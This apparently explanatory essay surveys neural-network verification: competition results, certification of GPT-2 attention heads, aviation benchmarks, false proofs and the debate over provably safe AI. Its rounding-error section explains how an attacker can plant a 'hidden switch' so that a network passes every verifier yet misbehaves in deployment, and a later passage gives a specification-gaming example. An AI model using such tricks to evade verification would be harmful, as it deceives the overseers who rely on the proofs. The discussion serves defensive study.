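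NNV3, the latest version of a tool that came fifth in the 2026 competition, extends verification to video classifiers, networks that take graphs as input, fairness properties and changes to a network's weights. For larger networks, NNV can switch to conformal prediction, a statistical method that estimates the range of outputs from samples. This gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so not all of NNV's results on large networks are proofs.

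### What has been proved about language models

VNN-COMP includes a sentence filter that recognises medical questions, or questions about whether a chatbot is human. A language model converts each sentence into numbers, and a separate shallow network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, classifies them. The verifier checks only this second network, not the language model.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the inside of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters that represents each token as 768 numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head calculates its own attention weights. They ask whether a head still gives the most weight to the same token when every number in the input changes by up to a small radius.

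The test used 60 sentences in which a name appears twice. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in the first layer that attend to the repeated name. At a radius of 0.0005, the method certified one of these heads on all 60 sentences and the other on only one. At 0.001, it certified the first head on 95% of the sentences, but neither head was certified at 0.002. The unaltered sentences alone would not have shown how differently the two heads respond to small changes.

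These radii are small for language. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, a radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3–7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the certificates do not cover replacing even one word with a synonym. They also concern where an attention head attends, and do not establish that the model's answer is true or harmless.

The results for the first layer are mathematical proofs. Zhang and colleagues also describe their certificates for later layers and for the whole model as sound, but these depend on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. Attacks and random tests found no counterexample in 450 checks, which supports the estimate but does not prove it. On GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters, the method certified 41.1% of cases, though attacks and sampling found no violation in 90.9%. The method took about 45 minutes per input.

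Some open-weight language models now have a trillion or more parameters, at least 8,000 times as many as GPT-2 small. They can take in whole books and write long answers, while these certificates concern short sentences. Researchers have proved narrower results about larger models. For example, Nazeri and colleagues calculated lower limits on the chance that Llama gives a harmful answer to a single prompt. Ladner and colleagues cite ZonoGPT, a 2026 project that aims to develop bounds for large GPT models. But none of these certificates shows that a current language model behaves safely across the prompts it receives in use.

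### Controllers in closed loop

A network that controls a machine affects its own future inputs. If it steers a drone to the left, its next decision starts from the drone's new position. To prove that the drone never hits a wall, a verifier has to bound every position the drone could reach over time. The bounds from one step become the starting region for the next, so errors build up. If each step widens the bounds by an extra 10%, after 50 steps they are about 117 times as wide as they should be.

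*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026) covers a separate, friendly competition for this kind of problem, in which the networks control systems that change continuously or that also switch between modes of operation. The organisers caution that their choice of benchmarks may favour some tools.

Some controller problems in VNN-COMP avoid the build-up of errors by using an invariant, a region that the system never leaves once it is inside. The verifier only has to check that one step from any state in the region ends inside the region. One benchmark applies this idea to networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. The properties must hold over the whole range of possible states, rather than within a small radius of one example. With an average time limit of about 90 seconds, α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 properties and refuted the other six.

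Another benchmark concerns the stability of a drone that moves in two dimensions. The system has 275 parameters and six inputs, and α,β-CROWN proved 68 properties and refuted 12 within an average time limit of 27 seconds. A shallow ReLU network approximates the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

### Trials in aviation

Aircraft makers need approval from regulators before they can use machine learning in safety-critical equipment. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, a report on formal methods for this purpose. Collins Aerospace has also given VNN-COMP a set of networks as a realistic test case.

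The networks estimate how much longer an aircraft component will last, based on sensor readings taken over time. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts when they need it rather than on a fixed schedule, and pilots could see them during flight. The three convolutional networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. Their developers specified three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5–40%.
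- Monotonicity: the estimate moves in the expected direction when readings shift by 5–20%.
- Range: the estimate falls within expected limits when the readings lie in a given range.

In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 problems, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples, under an average time limit of about six minutes. Several independent verifiers can therefore handle networks of this size, and the properties they check are closer to what an engineer would want to know than robustness around a single photograph.

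A second Collins Aerospace benchmark is much larger, with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its properties within the one-hour limit. This shows that tools can find errors in networks with that many inputs, but it doesn't show that they could prove such a network safe.

Another benchmark uses a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway using camera images. The set of all possible images is too large to verify, so researchers attached an image generator to the front of the network. The combined network has 203,000 parameters and only four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Each property requires the output to stay close to that of a simple linear model within a given region of the input space. Nine tools settled all 60 problems within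 an average time limit of 15 minutes, proving 59 properties and finding a counterexample to the other. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, and a real camera may record others.

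## What a verified property guarantees in use

A valid proof shows that a mathematical description of a network has a stated property. The proof makes a product safer only if the property matches what users need, the computer calculates what the description specifies, and the verifier has no bug that affects the result. Advocates of testing point to failures of all three kinds.

### What local robustness leaves out

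A network can be provably robust around an image and still label it wrongly. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, define robustness by the label that the network itself gives the image. Suppose the linear classifier with 784 weights of size 0.1 labels a handwritten 7 as a 3, with a score of 5. The radius formula proves that every image within 0.063 of it is also labelled a 3. The proof and the calculation are correct, but the label is wrong throughout the region. A larger radius would mean that more images of the same 7 get the wrong label.

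Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the network classifies correctly. This requires the true labels, which are known for test images but not for the images a product receives in use. AD-CERT's certified accuracy of 35.8% on CIFAR-10 is therefore proven for the 10,000 test images but is only a statistical estimate for new ones. The estimate has a margin of error of about one percentage point, and it holds only if the new images resemble the test set. A user could instead run a verifier on each new image. This is quick for a network with Lipschitz-limited layers but can take many minutes for others, and a successful proof would show only that the label is stable.

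Local robustness also covers just one kind of change. A radius of 8/255 allows each pixel to change by about 3% of the full range, so it does not cover a photograph that is 10% brighter. Turning a picture by a few degrees can change pixels at the edge of an object from black to white, which is far outside any radius in common use.

Proofs about text inputs have a similar problem. For the chatbot sentence filter in the verification competition, researchers created paraphrases by altering letters and words and by having a language model rewrite each sentence. As Ladner and colleagues describe, they converted each paraphrase to a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing them all. A proof covers every point in the box, but a customer's own wording may fall outside it.

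A region can also be too large. Some of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined had become convincing pictures of something else. A network that keeps its original label on such an image meets the definition of robustness but misclassifies the image.

### Rounding errors

Most verifiers analyze networks using real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but computers round the result of almost every operation. Jia and Rinard exploited this difference in two small, adversarially trained networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier by Tjeng and colleagues.

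Jia and Rinard first dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the network robust around it. Dimming it by a further ten-millionth would have made the proof fail. MIPVerify then located the point in the region where the predicted class had its smallest lead. Starting from there, they made random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, looking for a point where rounding errors would change the prediction.

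They tried this with 32 images from each dataset and five ways of computing a convolution in the PyTorch software library. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example even though MIPVerify had "proved" that none existed. Winograd convolution, a GPU method that gives up some precision for speed, accounted for 32 of the 82, which was half of the cases that used it.

Ordinary images are much less exposed to this attack, because Jia and Rinard set the brightness of the images they attacked so that MIPVerify could only just verify them. Verifiers with looser bounds, such as CROWN, also leave a safety margin. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, so there were no CROWN certificates for the attack to disprove.

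The danger is greater if an attacker supplies the network. Jia and Rinard built one in which the two scores differ by so little that a rounding error decides the prediction. CROWN certified it as robust, but Jia and Rinard found adversarial examples for all five ways of computing it. An attacker could add a layer that multiplies the scores by ten million to make them look normal. A company that accepted outside networks because they had passed a verifier would be open to this attack.

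More careful arithmetic in the verifier does not solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a product runs a different mathematical object from the one that verifiers analyse, because the result of a sum on a computer depends on the order of the operations. The usual double-precision format has no number between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, which gives

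(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

when the computer rounds down. GPUs divide sums among many processors, so the order can differ between machines and even between runs.

A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up. But if it adds the terms in the second order, nothing needs rounding, and it proves that the sum is exactly 1. This is true in real arithmetic, but deployed software that adds them in the first order gets 0.

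An attacker can use such a sum, s, as a hidden switch by adding 1,000 × (1 − s) to the score of a wrong class. The added term is zero in the network that the verifier analyses, where s is 1, but it decides every prediction on a machine where s is 0. Szász and colleagues misled every verifier they tested with networks whose behaviour depends on the order or precision of the calculation.

For a shallow model that nobody has tampered with, rounding is a minor problem. If the linear classifier with 784 weights has zero bias, standard error analysis shows that single-precision rounding can shift its score by at most about 0.004, whatever the order of the sum. The score is 5, so reducing the certified radius by 0.0001 is more than enough to restore the guarantee. In a deep network, later layers can enlarge the rounding errors of earlier ones, so a safe margin is harder to calculate than for the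 simplest shallow models and may have to be much larger.

Jia and Rinard consider several remedies. Verifying a slightly larger radius than necessary gives some margin, but that margin may be too small. Exact arithmetic in the verifier helps only if the product uses it too, and they knew of no deep learning library that offers it. Another remedy is to restrict values in the network to multiples of a fixed step. If the step is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error, and every machine gets the same answer. Binarised networks are the extreme case of this approach, but no tool in the 2026 competition could prove any property of the binarised traffic-sign networks.

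### False proofs and disputed counterexamples

Bugs in verifiers are hard to notice when one tool reports a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute. In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every property in a vision transformer benchmark. The results turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) made such errors easier to catch by creating properties known to be false. They trained 26 small networks to classify random points robustly, but to misclassify one planted point near the edge of the region around some of these points. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each could find. The benchmark also includes properties without planted counterexamples, so developers cannot assume every property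 is false.

The planted counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy tiny parts of the regions searched. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, a counterexample lay on average less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, while the regions had radii of 0.2 and 0.5. The 206 cases therefore also support the use of proof, since five million attack steps per region failed to find an existing error.

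Three verifiers reported proofs of properties that had planted counterexamples. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported proofs of all nine such properties of one network with average pooling, an operation that slides a window across the image and averages the values inside it. Both tools compute bounds with the same library, which treated the window as always moving by its own width. When it moved by a different distance, the library gave wrong bounds without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that a proof is correct.

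The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for 29 of the 30 planted counterexamples in two vision transformers and a network with tanh units. Its developers suspect a fault in its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. None of the tools reported a false proof for the fully connected ReLU networks or the convolutional ones without pooling, the kinds that verifiers have handled longest.

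The 2025 competition included 50 SoundnessBench properties, all of them false. NeuralSAT reported proofs for 12 and CORA for 18. Kaulen and colleagues scored the competition twice, with different rules for rounding, because they had found that some counterexamples broke a property on one machine but not when replayed on another, a problem they had not seen in earlier years. One rule required a counterexample to break the property exactly on the organisers' machine, and the other allowed it to miss by up to a millionth. NeuralSAT and CORA got full credit for their false proofs under the exact rule but lost 150 points for each one under the tolerant rule.

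The table gives the total number of wrong or unsupported verdicts on the regular benchmarks:

| Competition | Rule for counterexamples | Wrong or unsupported verdicts | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Exact | 62 | SobolBox, 55 |
| 2025 | May miss by a millionth | 495 | SobolBox, 437 |
| 2026 | Revised | 1,135 | Agate, 955 |

These totals combine false proofs with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. The second kind is less dangerous because it raises a false alarm rather than giving false assurance. Agate, an early prototype, never produced a valid counterexample, so most of its 955 errors are probably of that kind.

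In 2025, the tolerant rule raised the total number of errors because it accepted more counterexamples, which contradicted more of the reported proofs. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, whose errors on the sentence filter rose from 21 to 403. The choice of rule also changed some rankings. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV reported proofs for 190 of 200 properties. It ranked first under the exact rule but last under the tolerant rule, because counterexamples contradicted 19 of those proofs.

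However, a tolerant rule can also penalise a correct proof. Suppose a property requires a lead of at least zero, and the smallest lead in the region is exactly zero. The property is true, but a rule with a tolerance of a millionth would accept a point with that lead as a counterexample. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie exactly within the allowed inputs, and ran them all on one fixed version of the software. If a counterexample's output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its points, but a tool that reported a proof is no longer penalised. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that rounding in the reference software can still decide borderline cases.

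α,β-CROWN, which won both years, had no errors in 2025 under either rule and one in 2026, on SoundnessBench, out of more than 3,000 verdicts. This is a very low rate, but the organisers could detect a false proof only if they knew the answer or another tool found a counterexample.

### Checkable proofs and TorchLean

Proof certificates remove the need to trust the verifier, since a small separate program can check them. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such certificates as a long-term goal of the competition. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing method of producing proofs is tied to a particular verifier, so most tools still need to be tested on problems with known answers.

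A correct certificate can also apply to a different network from the one in use. Engineers usually train a network in one program, export it to a standard file format and verify the file. Some exporters record the operations in a single run, so they miss steps that the network takes only for other inputs. The training program and the verifier may also treat the borders of an image differently, or scale its pixels differently before the first layer.

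*TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network once, as a graph of basic operations in the proof language Lean. The same graph can run with real numbers for mathematical proofs, 32-bit rounding for execution, and intervals for computing bounds. Training, use and verification all refer to this definition. It also includes the size of each layer's input and output, so Lean rejects a network whose layer sizes do not match.

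An outside tool such as α,β-CROWN can still search for a certificate, which Lean then checks against the graph. A bug like the one in the pooling calculation could make the search fail or produce a certificate that Lean rejects, but it could not make Lean accept a false bound.

The proof does not cover some parts of the process, including the GPU code that TorchLean can use for speed. George and colleagues treat this code as an external component and have not verified it. If it adds numbers in a different order from the formal definition, the hidden switch that Szász and colleagues describe could still work. TorchLean makes its reliance on this code explicit, so engineers at least know what they have to check by other means.

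### The debate over provably safe AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that formal proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Their argument relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A very capable AI could write a program and a proof that the program meets a specification people have chosen. A simple checker would confirm the proof, and secure hardware would refuse to run any program without one. People would not have to trust the AI or understand how it found the proof, because even a superhuman AI cannot produce a valid proof of a false statement.

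Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is easier to verify than a huge network. This would avoid the loose bounds and unstable units that limit current verifiers. But it works only if the learned skill has a reasonably compact description. If a program for recognising dogs needs as many numbers as the original network, rewriting the network as code gains little.

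*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a more general framework. It combines a world model, which is a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. For a warehouse robot, the world model would describe how the robot and the people around it can move, and the specification might limit how fast the robot can be moving when it touches a person. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a certainty that none will occur.

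Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs work on systems whose rules people can write down in full. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules. Even if they did, a proof about a real situation would need accurate data about its starting conditions. Dickson therefore doubts that formal verification will give strong guarantees against the major threats from AI in the near term.

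Engineers could prove that a machine that makes DNA to order never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens, because comparing sequences is an exact calculation. But to prove that it never makes anything harmful, they would need a model of how every possible sequence affects the human body, which nobody has.

Supporters of proof can reply that a world model need not be complete if it is cautious. For instance, the machine could make only sequences that experts have already approved. This has the same drawback as loose interval bounds, since it would also block much that is harmless, including most new research. A company under commercial pressure might not accept this restriction.

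AI has greatly weakened another traditional objection, that formal proofs take too much expert labour. AI now writes machine-checked proofs that run to millions of lines, and both refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came with proofs in Lean. Nobody has to read every line of such a proof to accept the result, which supports Tegmark and Omohundro's argument about checking. Large certificates are therefore also less of an obstacle, even for properties that need half a million cases.

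Verification remains hard in the worst case even with better proof search, and some safe networks may have no proof short enough to write down.

Verification also leaves the problem of stating the right property. A mathematical conjecture usually has a precise statement, and mathematicians can read the short formal version and confirm that it matches. "Do not harm people" has no agreed mathematical statement. A specification of it could be very long, and the checker would not detect anything missing from it. An AI could help draft the specification, but people would still have to judge whether it captures what they want. Mistakes in the specification also matter more when the system is capable. A robot that has to leave no visible dirt can either clean the floor or cover the dirt with a rug, and a better planner is more likely to find the second option.

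World models have to come from observation, so proofs that rely on them still carry the uncertainty of testing. Suppose a proof limits the chance of a serious accident to one in a billion if the model is accurate, and engineers are 99% confident that it is. In the worst case, an accident is certain if the model is wrong, so the overall limit is just over 1%. Lowering that limit requires better evidence for the model rather than a stronger proof.

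Dickson's objection is weakest against proofs about software. Whether a program can read a file or open a network connection depends on rules that people wrote and can state exactly. Engineers could therefore verify the software that confines an AI system instead of the system itself, and the size and depth of the neural network would not affect the proof. They would still have to assume that the hardware behaves as specified. The proof would also not cover harm that people could do by acting on the system's answers.
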